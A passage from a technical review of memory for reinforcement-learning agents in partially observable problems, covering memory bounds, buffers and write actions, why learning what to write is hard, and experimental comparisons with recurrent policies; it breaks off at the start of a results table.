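With 6 observations, 4 actions and at most 3 beliefs per observation, the terms are 3, 2 and 2 bits, so 7 bits of memory are enough. Their 128 possible values cover the at most 72 combinations to store, plus one value to mark the start of an episode. If the policy writes to memory in parallel with acting, it chooses among 4 × 128 = 512 combined actions.

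A good policy can need far less memory than the bound. The five-location cart has 3 observations, 2 actions and up to 6 beliefs per observation, because a cart in the middle could be at any of three locations, loaded or empty. The bound is $2 + 3 + 1 = 6$ bits, but one bit supports the optimal policy. One bit is not sufficiently expressive, since it cannot separate six beliefs, but it is enough here because the optimal move is the same for all three "empty" beliefs and the same for all three "loaded" ones. For a deterministic policy, the memory has to separate two histories only if the policy would act differently after them, either immediately or after some later sequence of observations.

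Sinha and Mahajan give a different guarantee. An internal state is enough for optimal decisions if it and the next action predict the expected reward and the next internal state as well as the whole history does. A belief meets this condition, but the cart's observation and bit together don't, because they don't reveal how far away the next end is. They still allow optimal decisions, so this condition, too, is sufficient but not necessary.

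The guarantees for the buffers put a stricter condition on how the belief depends on the past. OAk is sufficiently expressive if the belief depends only on the last $k$ observation–action pairs, and Ok and Kk are sufficiently expressive if it depends only on the last $k$ observations. In the proof, the agent pushes at every step, so the proof doesn't use the agent's freedom to skip entries in Ok and OAk.

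### When there are infinitely many beliefs

If $u$ is infinite, no finite $k$ satisfies the bound, and this can happen even in a simple problem. Suppose the cart stands still, equally likely to be loaded or empty, and keeps reading the scale that is right 80% of the time. After $d$ more "heavy" readings than "light" ones, the probability of a load is $4^d/(1+4^d)$, which is different for every $d$. If the episode can last forever, the list of possible beliefs is infinite. A time limit makes it finite. With at most 100 readings, $d$ lies between $-100$ and $100$, so 8 bits can hold it.

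Whether the memory must be countably or uncountably infinite depends on what it must cover. *Risk-Averse Decision Making Under Uncertainty* calls for uncountably many internal states, enough to cover every conceivable belief. But a policy that starts from a known distribution, with finitely many observations and actions, can encounter only countably many histories. A controller with countably many nodes can therefore represent any policy, as *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) states.

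An agent with finite memory may not be able to act optimally, but it can come close. Hansen notes that some POMDPs have no optimal finite-state controller. His algorithm starts with a finite controller and repeatedly improves it by changing, adding or removing nodes, and he proves that it gets within any chosen distance of the optimal value in a finite number of rounds. On nine small test problems, averaging about nine states, it found small optimal controllers for five. On the other four, it built controllers with a couple of hundred to several hundred nodes without reaching the optimum. Several hundred nodes take only nine or ten bits of memory, so the difficulty in these problems was working out what each node should do, not the amount of memory needed.

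Even if the set of beliefs is infinite, the agent may need only a few memory nodes when the optimal policy treats large groups of beliefs alike, as it does for the cart.

### What an LSTM would have to write

Toro Icarte and colleagues used a 128-unit LSTM as a comparison in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds. An LSTM passes two numbers per unit to the next step, the unit's output and its cell state, so this one carries 256 numbers, or 8,192 bits at 32 bits each. MiniGrid has seven actions, so storing the last action as well would add three bits.

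On a computer, this recurrent policy is therefore a finite-state controller with at most $2^{8192}$ (about $10^{2466}$) nodes, and the translation applies to it exactly. The equivalence holds in principle, but a policy that picks its write from a list of possible contents, as in the designs of the previous section, would need a list of that length, which no computer could store.

A network can produce the memory contents piece by piece instead of choosing from a list of possible contents. Zhang and colleagues have their policy output one real number for each number in memory, so 256 outputs would be enough for this LSTM's state. Producing the numbers separately loses nothing because an LSTM's update is deterministic, so the input determines the correct value of each number. The memoryless policy then performs the same calculation as the LSTM, with about the same amount of computation.

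### What the translation does not guarantee

The proofs compare finished policies, so they don't guarantee that a learning algorithm can find one version as easily as the other. An agent with a sufficiently expressive memory can still learn to use it poorly. The two versions may also receive different training signals. Recurrent networks usually learn by backpropagation through time, which traces an error back through earlier hidden states and adjusts the calculations that produced them. Zhang and colleagues trained their memory policies without backpropagation through time, even though the policies had the structure of a recurrent network. Instead, a separate optimizer chose useful memory values for each practice run, and the policy learned to imitate them.

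The objective can differ as well. The translation uses only the policy's probabilities, so the discount factor does not appear in the proofs. The cart's four rules would translate into the same two-node controller whether they came from a learner with $\gamma = 0.9$, a learner with $\gamma = 0.99$ or a programmer who wrote them by hand.

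## Why is it hard to learn what to write?

Learning what to write is hard because a write helps only if the agent later reads it correctly, and the agent is still learning to read. The reward also arrives late, so the learning method has to work out which earlier write led to it. Many standard methods do this by treating the agent's input as the full state, which it usually isn't when the agent has external memory.

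### A shortcut that looks better than the right action

The cart can act optimally even though its observation and bit don't identify the full state. Toro Icarte and colleagues built a small *recall task* to show that a learner can still go wrong when one input covers several situations. The observation never changes, and the agent has three actions, $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$. The episode ends after three steps, with a reward of 1 if the agent took the actions in that order and 0 otherwise.

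OA1 memory, a single slot in which the agent can store its latest observation and action, is enough for an optimal policy. The agent takes $a_1$ when the slot is empty, $a_2$ when it contains $a_1$, and $a_3$ when it contains $a_2$, storing the first two actions as it takes them. But the slot can also contain $a_2$ because the agent started with $a_2$, and then no later action can earn the reward.

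Q-learning, a standard method for fully observable problems, ignores this difference. After taking action $a$ at input $x$, receiving reward $r$ and arriving at input $x'$, it moves its estimate $\hat q(x,a)$ towards the one-step target

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat q(x', a') .$$

Suppose the agent has learned the optimal policy. Its estimate for $a_3$ with $a_2$ in the slot is 1, so its estimate for starting with $a_1$ is $\gamma^2$. Now it explores by starting with $a_2$ and storing it. It receives no reward, but the best estimate at its next input is 1, so the target is $\gamma$.

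| First action, stored in the slot | True value | One-step estimate | Estimate with $\gamma = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | $\gamma^2$ | $\gamma^2$ | 0.81 |
| $a_2$ | 0 | $\gamma$ | 0.9 |

Since $\gamma > \gamma^2$ for any discount factor between 0 and 1, Q-learning switches from the optimal policy to one that starts with $a_2$. The agent then earns nothing, so its estimate for $a_3$ falls, and then its estimate for starting with $a_2$ falls too. Eventually $a_1$ has the highest estimate again, the agent relearns the optimal policy, and the cycle can restart. Toro Icarte and colleagues tested the learned policy every 10,000 training steps and found that it kept switching between the optimal policy and one that earned nothing.

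They call such transitions *non-Markovian shortcuts*. Free memory has more of them than OA1. The recall task needs two bits, and the agent can write the code for "two steps done" while taking any of the three actions. If the write is the same, all three first actions have the same one-step target, because the next input consists of the unchanging observation and whatever the agent wrote. Q-learning was indeed less stable with two bits than with OA1. In the gravity domain, writing "off" without pressing the button is also such a shortcut, because it skips the trip to the button.

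### Convergence to the wrong values

The cycle depends on the agent changing its behaviour as its estimates change. If the agent instead collects its experience with a fixed policy $\mu$, Q-learning does settle. Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2025), in *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs*, prove this for a version with a regulariser, such as a bonus for choosing actions more randomly, and cite earlier proofs for the plain version. The limit is the solution of an artificial MDP whose states are the agent's inputs $z$. Its reward is an average over the hidden states,

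$$r_\mu(z,a) = \sum_s r(s,a)\, \zeta_\mu(s \mid z),$$

where $\zeta_\mu(s \mid z)$ is the long-run probability of state $s$ given input $z$ under $\mu$. The transition probabilities are averages of the same kind. A different $\mu$ therefore gives different values.

An agent that follows these values can still choose the wrong action. This happens in the recall task with OA1, plain Q-learning, $\gamma = 0.9$ and a $\mu$ that picks every combination of action and write with equal probability. When the slot contains $a_2$, the agent has taken $a_1$ and then $a_2$ in only 2 of 15 cases, so $r_\mu$ for $a_3$ is about 0.13. Solving the artificial MDP gives a value of about 0.16 for starting with $a_2$ and storing it, compared with 0.08 for $a_1$. The policy that follows these estimates never earns the reward.

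### Waiting for more of the reward

A learner can avoid the shortcut by relying more on observed rewards and less on stored estimates. An $n$-step estimate adds up the next $n$ discounted rewards and uses a stored estimate only for what comes after them. A whole-episode, or Monte Carlo, estimate uses no stored estimates. In the recall task, the whole-episode return is 0 after starting with $a_2$ and $\gamma^2$ after starting with $a_1$ and then following the optimal policy, so these returns correctly rank $a_1$ above $a_2$.

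The difference between short and long estimates can show that the input is incomplete. TD($\lambda$) blends the two kinds, ranging from one-step estimates at $\lambda = 0$ to whole-episode estimates at $\lambda = 1$. *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (2024) proposes measuring partial observability by the gap between estimates at two values of $\lambda$. The gap is zero when the agent sees the full state. In the recall task with $\gamma = 0.9$, the gap for starting with $a_2$ is 0.9.

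In the gravity domain, Toro Icarte and colleagues found that a learner using 20-step estimates did far better than one using 5-step estimates. A larger buffer also helped the 5-step learner. In the recall task, two slots can distinguish "$a_1$, then $a_2$" from "$a_2$ alone", which removes the shortcut. But long returns have higher variance, because each one includes the effects of every later random choice and event. Nangue Tasse, Riemer and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Sliding Windows*, prove that one-step methods converge if all histories that leave the same memory contents have the same value, a condition the recall task doesn't meet.

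### Changing a write changes what the memory means

Even exact values don't guarantee success. Write $\bar o = \langle o, m \rangle$ for the agent's input, $s$ for the full state of the memory-augmented environment and $a$ for a combined action and write. The value of $a$ at that input is an average over the states that could lie behind it:

$$q_\pi(\bar o, a) = \sum_s P_\pi(s \mid \bar o)\, q_\pi(s, a).$$

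In an MDP, the agent can move its policy any distance towards the highest-valued actions without making the policy worse. When the agent has a memory, the same move can also change $P_\pi(s \mid \bar o)$, because a new writing rule changes which situations lead to a given memory content.

Suppose an agent sees a red or a green light, each half of the time, and writes one bit. At the next step, it sees only the bit and earns 1 for naming the colour. Let $x$ be the probability that it writes by the code "1 for red, 0 for green" and not by the reverse code, and let $y$ be the probability that it reads by the first code. It names the right colour with probability

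$$V = xy + (1-x)(1-y).$$

Either code works perfectly if the agent uses it for both writing and reading. Suppose the agent writes by the first code with probability $x = 0.6$ and reads by it with probability $y = 0.4$, so that $V = 0.48$. Because the agent usually reads by the reverse code, the best change to its writing alone is to always use the reverse code. Because it usually writes by the first code, the best change to its reading alone is to always use the first code. If the agent makes both changes fully, it names the wrong colour every time. If it moves only a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the way on both, $V = 0.48 + 0.24\varepsilon - 0.72\varepsilon^2$, which is an improvement for any $\varepsilon$ between 0 and one third.

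Jaakkola, Singh and Jordan, in *Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems*, prove the general rule for average reward per step. Changing the policy from $\pi$ to $(1-\varepsilon)\pi + \varepsilon\pi_1$ changes the average reward by

$$\Delta R = \varepsilon \sum_{\bar o} P_\pi(\bar o) \sum_a \pi_1(a \mid \bar o)\,[\,q_\pi(\bar o,a) - v_\pi(\bar o)\,] + O(\varepsilon^2),$$

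where $v_\pi(\bar o)$ is the average of $q_\pi(\bar o, a)$ over the current policy's choices. The $\varepsilon^2$ term contains the effect of the change in $P_\pi(s \mid \bar o)$. For small steps the first term dominates, so a policy that picks higher-valued actions increases the reward. The method stops when no such step is left, which may be at a policy that is only locally the best.

In the light example, learning also stalls at $x = y = 0.5$. Better writing doesn't help there because the agent reads at random, and better reading doesn't help because the bit is random. $V$ increases only if both change. Noise in training would usually move the agent away from this point, but the slopes near it are small, so progress is slow.

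### Settling for 0.75

A second recall task from Toro Icarte and colleagues has a worse trap. An episode lasts two steps, the observation never changes, and the agent has four actions. The reward comes at the end:

| First action | Then 0 | Then 1 | Then 2 | Then 3 | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.75 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | −5 | 0.5 | −1 |
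| 3 | 0 | 0.5 | −5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Column average | −1.25 | 0.5 | −2.38 | 0.56 | |

The best action sequence is 0 then 2, which earns a reward of 1. One bit of memory is enough, because the agent can take action 0 and write 1, then take action 2 when it reads 1.

The learner is idealised: an oracle gives it the exact value of every action under its current policy, and it repeatedly moves a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the way towards the highest-valued actions. It starts by choosing all actions and writes with equal probability, so the memory holds no information about the first action. At the second step, action 2 therefore averages −2.38, and action 3 looks best. While the second action is random, the best first action is 1. (The memory's starting content can reappear at the second step, which changes the exact values but not this choice.) As the learner shifts towards 1 and then 3, both choices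 look even better, and it settles on a reward of 0.75.

Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that this happens with any number of bits. Extra bits give the agent more possible memory contents, but as long as it chooses among them at random, none of them helps it recognise that it took action 0.

The proof assumes that the learner breaks ties between writes in favour of the larger binary number. If $\varepsilon$ is below 1, the result doesn't depend on this rule, because from the uniform start only writes tie, never world actions. Suppose the first tie goes to the starting content instead. After that update, the other contents are more likely to lead to action 3, which earns 0.75 after action 1, while the starting content is more likely to lead to a second action 1, which earns 0.5. The learner then favours the other contents and still ends at 0.75.

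The uniform start matters. A learner that begins close enough to the optimal policy stays there, because small changes only lower its reward. A learner with OA1 memory also escapes the trap, because a stored action 0 identifies the one case where action 2 is good.

But structured memory can also fail. In a three-step variant with actions 0 and 1, the best sequence is 0, 1, 0, which earns 3. An OA1 slot containing 1 can mean that the agent has taken 0 and then 1, or only 1. Taking 0 next completes the best sequence in the first case and leads to a penalty of 100 in the second. The idealised learner therefore avoids 0 when the slot contains 1, and misses the best sequence. Larger buffers solved the problem.

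### Testing one changed step at a time

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's probabilities in whichever direction increases expected reward fastest, and they have the same weakness. *Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes* (DeWeese and Qu, 2026) traces it to how the gradient measures the effect of a new action. If the action's probability rises from zero to a tiny $d\theta$, a sequence that uses it twice has a probability of at most $(d\theta)^2$, which contributes nothing to the gradient, so the gradient captures the new action's effect only in sequences that use it once.

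DeWeese and Qu give an example with a left state, a right state and a policy that cannot tell them apart. Changing state costs 2, staying on the left costs 1 per step, and staying on the right is free. With $\gamma = 0.8$, an agent that starts on the left and always chooses "left" has a total discounted cost of 5. Choosing "right" once and then going back to "left" raises this to 6.8, so following the gradient makes "right" less likely. Four consecutive choices of "right" would lower the cost to about 4.5, and choosing "right" forever would lower it to 2. DeWeese and Qu call the gradient myopic, although the objective includes the cost of every later step. The gradient misses the improvement because it only measures the effect of changing the action at one step at a time.

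A new memory code needs at least two changes, one when the agent writes and one when it reads. DeWeese and Qu propose a *k-step gradient*, which draws a deterministic policy at random and follows it for $k$ steps before drawing again. They prove that the result approaches the best deterministic policy in the class exponentially fast as $k$ grows. Memoryless policies with external memory fit their setting because the agent's input is a fixed function of the enlarged state. The proof assumes that the learner can represent any distribution over the deterministic policies, but the number of these policies grows quickly with memory size. The cart with one bit has six inputs and four combined actions, so it has $4^6 = 4{,}096$ deterministic policies. With two bits, it has about 69 billion.

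Kar, Chandak and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning*, keep the ordinary gradient and derive it for an agent that learns its memory update $\nu$ and its action rule $\phi$ together:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} R_{t:H}\,\big(\nabla \log \nu(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t) + \nabla \log \phi(a_t \mid z_t)\big)\Big].$$

Here $J$ is the expected total reward and $R_{t:H}$ is the reward from step $t$ to the end of the episode at step $H$. Each memory update receives credit for all the reward from its step onwards, just as each action does. Kar and colleagues prove that the gradient goes to zero, but this doesn't guarantee a good policy, because the gradient is also zero at the stalling point of the light example. Their bound on the average squared gradient after $K$ episodes scales as $H^{3.5}/\sqrt{K}$, up to logarithmic factors. Doubling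 the episode length would therefore require 128 times as many episodes for the same bound, though actual learning may be much faster.

The problem is easier when the reader doesn't change. *Learning What to Remember* (2026) treats memory writing as a POMDP in which each action is a complete new version of the memory, and a separate, fixed reader determines the reward. In the light example, a fixed reader means $y$ is constant. The slope for writing is then $2y - 1$ wherever the writer starts, so the writer cannot stall unless the reader guesses at random.

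### Which action gets the blame?

Peshkin and colleagues compared two learners that use whole-episode returns. SARSA(1) keeps a table of action values and, after each trial, adjusts the value of each input–action pair towards the reward that followed. Leemon Baird and Andrew Moore's VAPS (Value And Policy Search) can combine value estimation with a direct search for better policies, but the version in this comparison, VAPS(1), uses only the search.

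On the five-location load-unload problem, Peshkin and colleagues gave the cart one bit of memory and made writing to it a separate step. They ran each learner 50 times for 1,000 trials, ending a trial with a reward of −1 if it took four times as long as the optimal solution. The two learners performed about equally well. Most runs reached the optimal length of nine steps and stayed there, though a few reached it and then got worse.

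Peshkin and colleagues then added a second loading place and punished the cart for picking up its load there. VAPS(1) consistently came close to the optimal policy, but SARSA(1) did not. They attribute this to credit assignment. Even a cart with a good policy sometimes picks up the wrong load while exploring, and SARSA(1) then blames every choice in the trial equally, including the sensible ones. VAPS(1) scales its adjustment for action $a$ at input $x$ by

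$$\frac{N_{x,a} - \mathbb{E}[N_{x,a}]}{c},$$

where $N_{x,a}$ is the number of times the agent took that action there, the expectation is what its policy predicted given its visits to $x$, and $c$ is a temperature that controls how randomly it acts. If the agent takes an action with a probability of 0.95 once, the numerator is 0.05. For an action with a probability of 0.05, it is 0.95, so a rare mistake receives 19 times as much blame as a routine move.

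Long returns were important for both methods. SARSA worked best with $\lambda = 1$, and VAPS had to rely almost entirely on policy search. The experiments used at most one bit of memory, and Toro Icarte and colleagues note that the approach did not scale to more complex problems.

### Rewarding the agent for remembering

Alper Demir, in *Learning What to Memorize*, doesn't wait for the task reward to reach the write. His agent has an Ok buffer with $c$ slots and receives an extra reward at every step that depends on the new contents $m$:

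$$R^{\text{int}}(m) = \beta\Big[\sum_{o \in m} (1 - P(o)) - c\Big].$$

$P(o)$ is the frequency of observation $o$ so far, and $\beta$, between 0 and 1, sets the strength. The reward is never positive, but it is closest to zero when the buffer is full of rare observations. Demir reasons that in an ambiguous environment, rare observations are the ones that help an agent work out where it is.

The five-location cart sees "middle" on six of the eight steps of its direct route and each end on one. With one slot and $\beta = 1$, it receives −1 at each step for an empty slot, −0.75 for holding "middle" and −0.125 for holding an end. Pushing at an end therefore raises the reward in the same step, before the cart has used the information.

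Demir combined this reward with Sarsa($\lambda$) at $\lambda = 0.9$ and averaged 50 runs on each of three tasks. On load-unload, the agent learned faster than VAPS(1) and updated its memory only at the ends of the corridor. In a maze where 20% of moves could go in a random direction, it came close to optimal with one memory slot, while VAPS(1) failed with three bits. In a branching maze, the first two observations showed which turns to take. The agent kept them in memory until it needed them, then replaced the one it had used. Without the extra reward, it learned slowly in the branching maze, and setting $\beta$ to only 0.2 made it clearly faster, so the buffer alone doesn't explain the improvement.

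The extra reward also changes what the agent is maximizing. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the cart's penalties on the direct route add up to about −0.71, which outweighs the 0.48 that the delivery is worth. Rare observations may also be useless, and Demir acknowledges that some problems may need other criteria. If a meaningless light flashed on one step in a hundred, the cart would be penalized 0.01 per step for remembering the flash and about 0.125 for remembering which end it last visited.

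## How do these policies compare with recurrent policies in experiments?

In the most direct comparison, agents that chose which observations to store beat an LSTM on tasks where a few past events determine the right action much later. Agents that wrote plain bits learned unreliably. More recent studies show that recurrent policies are good at replacing outdated information, but those studies include no agent with write actions.

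### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Both agents should use the same learning algorithm, collect the same amount of experience and be tuned equally carefully. Memory size and computation are harder to equalise. An LSTM carries a vector of numbers from step to step, while a buffer with three slots stores three whole observations. An experimenter can match memory size, the number of trainable parameters or training time, but seldom all three.

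Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, compared seven recurrent and transformer architectures and matched the size of their recurrent states. They acknowledge that matching parameters or training time instead could have changed how the models compare. Their benchmark, POPGym Arcade, consists of ten Atari-style games, each in a fully observable version $\mathcal{M}$ and a partially observable version $\mathcal{P}$. With both versions, they can separate two effects that the return mixes together. Let $J(f, \cdot)$ be the return of an agent with memory $f$, and $J(\cdot)$ the return of the same agent without it:

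$$\text{Gap} = J(f,\mathcal{M}) - J(f,\mathcal{P}), \qquad \text{Bias} = J(f,\mathcal{M}) - J(\mathcal{M}).$$

The gap is the return an agent loses because it has to infer the hidden state. The bias is the change in return from adding a memory to an agent that doesn't need one, for example because the network becomes harder to train. Rearranging gives $J(f,\mathcal{P}) = J(\mathcal{M}) + \text{Bias} - \text{Gap}$, so two memories can earn the same return for different reasons. For example, Gated Delta Net and MinGRU scored 0.469 and 0.471. Gated Delta Net was better at inferring the hidden state, with a gap smaller by 0.090, but it interfered more with learning, with a bias more negative by 0.091. All seven architectures had a negative bias.

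The experiments with write actions described below don't separate the two effects. When a buffer beats an LSTM in these experiments, the LSTM may have failed to retain information, or it may have been harder to train.

### How each kind learns to store

A policy with write actions learns from the reward that follows each write. In the policy gradient from the previous section, that reward is a single number per write, so the agent has to try different writes over many episodes to learn which ones help.

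Backpropagation through time gives a recurrent policy more detailed information. If $\ell_t$ is the training error at step $t$, the contribution of an earlier hidden state $z_k$ to the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial \ell_t}{\partial z_t}\,\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial z_{t-1}} \cdots \frac{\partial z_{k+1}}{\partial z_k}\,\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial \theta},$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. The product shows in which direction each number in $z_k$ should have been different, without any trial of the alternative. But it has one factor for every step of delay. If each factor shrinks the signal by 10%, less than 0.003% of it is left after 100 steps. The calculation must also go back over the whole sequence, so designers often cut it off after a fixed number of steps, and a cue from before the cut-off gets no signal at all. Nangue Tasse and colleagues point out a further cost: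 whenever training changes the weights, the hidden states that the old weights produced are out of date, and the agent has to compute them again from the history.

A recurrent network also has an advantage early in training because it retains information before it has learned anything. In their study of frozen networks, Wang and colleagues showed the agent one bit and tested its recall after a delay. A linear recurrent unit (LRU) with random, untrained weights allowed perfect recall over 256 steps, compared with 512 for a trained one. With a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM, the limit was 128 steps with or without training. By contrast, an Ok buffer with three slots loses most observations quickly at the start of training, when the agent pushes with probability one half at each step. A newly stored observation has only about a 5% chance of remaining after ten steps,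 so the agent gets few chances to learn what it is useful for.

Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem with guided policy search, in which their policy imitated memory values that an optimizer had chosen. According to Toro Icarte and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues had found that standard reinforcement learning did not work because the reward alone gave the agent too little information about how to control its memory. The results from Zhang and colleagues show that a network without recurrence can use a memory of real numbers once something else has picked the values, but not that an agent can learn to pick them from reward.

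### Buffers against an LSTM

Toro Icarte and colleagues trained their agents from reward alone. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can change the policy, and ran it 30 times for each memory in each of six environments.

The two *Hallway* environments have three rooms joined by a corridor, and the agent sees only the room it is in. In one, pressing a button makes a cookie appear in one of two other rooms, and the agent gets a reward for eating it. In the other, the agent has to fetch two keys, one at a time, to open two doors. Both tasks repeat for 10,000 steps, so the agent makes many trips through the corridor, where everything looks the same but the right move depends on what it saw before. PPO with an Ok or OAk buffer of six slots solved both tasks, while PPO with an LSTM did no better than acting at random.

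In the MiniGrid environments, the agent must either open a red door before a blue one or look at an object and then find the matching one at the other end of a maze. Toro Icarte and colleagues made these tasks harder by letting the agent see only a 3-by-3 area. Agents with three-slot buffers learned good policies in every run, while about half of the LSTM runs ended with poor ones.

The two Atari games, Pong and Seaquest, need little memory. The agent received one frame at a time. A single frame doesn't show which way the ball or the enemies are moving, but the previous few frames do. A fixed window is therefore enough, and Toro Icarte and colleagues did not expect anything to beat it. An Ok buffer with three slots did about as well as a three-slot window in Pong and better than the LSTM in Seaquest. OAk did badly in both games with PPO but well in Pong with DDQN, a method based on action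 values. Its memory could therefore hold what Pong requires, and the difficulty was learning to use it with PPO.

Plain bits were much less reliable. In the gravity domain, where one bit is enough, neither Q-learning nor an actor-critic method with 5-step returns learned to use the bit consistently. Sarsa($\lambda$) with whole-episode returns learned to use it, but its performance was unstable. Bits also enlarge the action set. In Hallway, six bits give the agent 256 combined actions, compared with eight for an Ok buffer.

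Stored observations have another advantage over bits, which the red and green light from the previous section illustrates. Suppose the agent can store the light itself instead of a code for it. It does so with probability $x$, names the right colour with probability $y$ if the light is in memory, and guesses otherwise. Its chance of being right is

$$V = xy + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-x).$$

At $x = y = 0.5$, where learning stalled with a free bit, the slope for reading is now $x$, which is 0.5. A stored red light always means red, so the agent no longer has to invent a code while learning to read it. Reading therefore improves first, and once $y$ is above 0.5, storing the light more often increases reward.

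The LSTM lost despite being tuned. In Hallway, Toro Icarte and colleagues gave it its own learning rate and 128-step returns, instead of the 2,048-step returns the other agents used, because these settings worked slightly better for it than the others they tried. In MiniGrid, they adjusted its learning rate, which improved its results considerably. It also had the same network as the other agents plus an extra recurrent layer. However, they tested only one type of recurrent network and did not match the sizes of the memories.

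The buffers were usually faster to train as well. Toro Icarte and colleagues timed 200,000 steps with each memory. The numbers show how many times faster than the LSTM each buffer was:

| Environment | Ok, CPU | Ok, GPU | OAk, CPU | OAk, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway, cookie | 9.85 | 2.03 | 8.24 | 1.92 |
| Hallway, keys | 5.37 | 2.93 | 4.32 | 2.75 |
| MiniGrid, doors | 2.18 | 2.94 | 2.48 | 2.34 |
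| MiniGrid, matching | 2.80 | 2.07 | 2.40 | 2.76 |
| Pong | 1.51 | 1.71 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Seaquest | 1.06 | 2.11 | 0.21 | 0.40 |

Ok was faster than the LSTM everywhere, by a factor of 1.06 to 9.85 on CPUs. OAk was slower in both Atari games, and in Seaquest it took almost five times as long on CPUs. The large factors in Hallway may partly reflect the different settings, since an agent that learns from 128-step returns usually updates its network more often than one that waits for 2,048 steps. The times in the table are for a fixed number of steps, not the time needed to learn the task.

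### Choosing what to discard

An Ok buffer always drops its oldest entry to make room. If the oldest entry is the important one, the agent can't store anything new once the buffer is full without losing something it needs sooner or later. *Adaptive Stacking*, the method of Nangue Tasse and colleagues, lets the agent choose which entry to drop. The agent's input is a stack $s_t$ of $k$ observations, the last of which is the current one. Along with its world action, the agent picks a slot $i_t$ from 1 to $k$, and the stack becomes

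$$s_{t+1} = \text{push}(\text{pop}(s_t, i_t), x_{t+1}),$$

where $x_{t+1}$ is the next observation. Picking the last slot discards the current observation, so the older ones stay. This is a write action in the full sense, because the policy chooses it and learns it from reward.

Their main test is the T-maze. The agent sees a red or green cue, walks down a grey corridor and must turn towards the matching goal at a junction. A fixed window must be as long as the maze to still contain the cue at the junction, and Nangue Tasse and colleagues call this length $k^*$. An adaptive stack needs only two slots, one for the cue and one for the current observation, however long the corridor is. They call the smallest sufficient stack size $\kappa$. If the agent also has to find its own way and can take any amount of time to reach the junction, $k^*$ is infinite, but $\kappa$ is still 2.

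They prove that if an algorithm uses unbiased value estimates, such as whole-episode returns, and converges to an optimal policy with a window of $k^*$ observations, it also does so with an adaptive stack of $\kappa$, provided that the policy class is expressive enough. Convergence to an optimal policy is a demanding premise because, as they acknowledge, learners with neural networks are generally guaranteed only a local optimum, even with a full window. Their definition of $\kappa$ is also strict, since it requires a policy that acts optimally after every history. The one-slot buffer in the three-step recall task of the previous section would not meet this requirement. A policy that takes the best sequence, 0, 1, 0, cannot respond properly to a wrong first action. It takes 0 next and receives −100, when taking 1 would have limited the penalty to −10.

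The convergence result for one-step methods from the previous section requires histories that share a stack to have the same value. Nangue Tasse and colleagues call this condition *value consistency* and write it, for any histories $h$ and $h'$ and a policy $\pi$, as

$$P(h \mid s_t, \pi) > 0 \ \text{ and } \ P(h' \mid s_t, \pi) > 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad V^{\pi}(h) = V^{\pi}(h').$$

Under this condition, if one policy looks at least as good as another when judged by the stack, it is also at least as good when judged by the full history. A learning algorithm can then rank policies correctly even though the stack leaves out most of the past.

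Nangue Tasse and colleagues say the condition holds in goal-reaching tasks where only the goal gives a reward, including most of their test environments. Read literally, though, it fails in their T-maze example. In a three-cell corridor, an agent that holds the green cue and sees grey could be in any of the cells, whose true values are $\gamma^3$, $\gamma^2$ and $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the stack's average value is 0.81, but the true value in the first cell is 0.73. The error does no harm because the best move is the same in all three cells. The successful T-maze runs therefore show that one-step learning can work outside the condition, as long as histories that share a stack have the same best action.

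In T-mazes that never reset, Q-learning with a two-slot adaptive stack got about as much reward as with a window of length $k^*$, and much more than with a two-slot window when the corridor was long. Nangue Tasse and colleagues also counted the steps on which the cue was missing from memory. Learning to keep the cue was harder in longer mazes if the stack size stayed fixed, and easier with more slots.

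Agents trained with PPO for a million steps in a maze of length 16 were then tested in a maze of length one million. Those with a two-slot adaptive stack always chose the right goal, while those with a 16-slot window, which had been long enough in training, failed. A feedforward network or a transformer cannot avoid this failure, because the cue drops out of the window after 16 steps.

The adaptive stack can handle the longer maze because it holds the same two items, the cue and a grey cell, all the way down the corridor. An agent that has learned to discard grey cells there applies the same rule on step ten and on step 900,000. However, the rule must be almost deterministic. If the agent had a one-in-a-million chance of dropping the cue at each step, it would lose the cue in 63% of the long mazes.

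Nangue Tasse and colleagues obtained these results with three kinds of policy reading the stack: a feedforward network, an LSTM and a transformer. A policy can therefore combine write actions with recurrence. The stack determines which observations reach the policy, and the LSTM processes them. A shorter stack also saves a transformer a lot of computation, because the network compares every pair of inputs. A stack of 16 has 256 pairs, and a stack of two has four.

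The advantage over windows of the same size held in four harder environments, including a Rubik's cube with only one face visible at a time. In a robot-arm task, the goal moved every 50 steps and was visible for only two steps after each move. Four slots did better there than a 50-step window, although Nangue Tasse and colleagues acknowledge that this task violates value consistency. All these baselines, including the LSTM, read a window of recent observations. The experiments therefore show that choosing what to keep is better than keeping the most recent observations, but they do not compare the method with an LSTM that receives one observation at a time.

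### Replacing outdated memories

In the T-maze, the agent only has to remember one cue. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that must also forget old cues. Its *Endless T-Maze* is a chain of corridors, each with a new cue that makes the previous one useless. The paper compares an LSTM trained with PPO, a transformer called GTrXL, and two structured memories. Fast and Forgetful Memory (FFM) lets stored traces fade at set rates, and Stable Hadamard Memory (SHM) learns to strengthen or weaken the entries of a matrix.

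Shchendrigin and colleagues describe the structured memories as external, but an update rule inside the network changes them at every step, and gradient-based training adjusts that rule. No policy in the study chooses to write to memory, because the agent can only move forward, turn left or turn right in this maze.

The table gives the fraction of episodes in which the agent made every turn correctly:

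| Task | LSTM | GTrXL | SHM | FFM | No memory |
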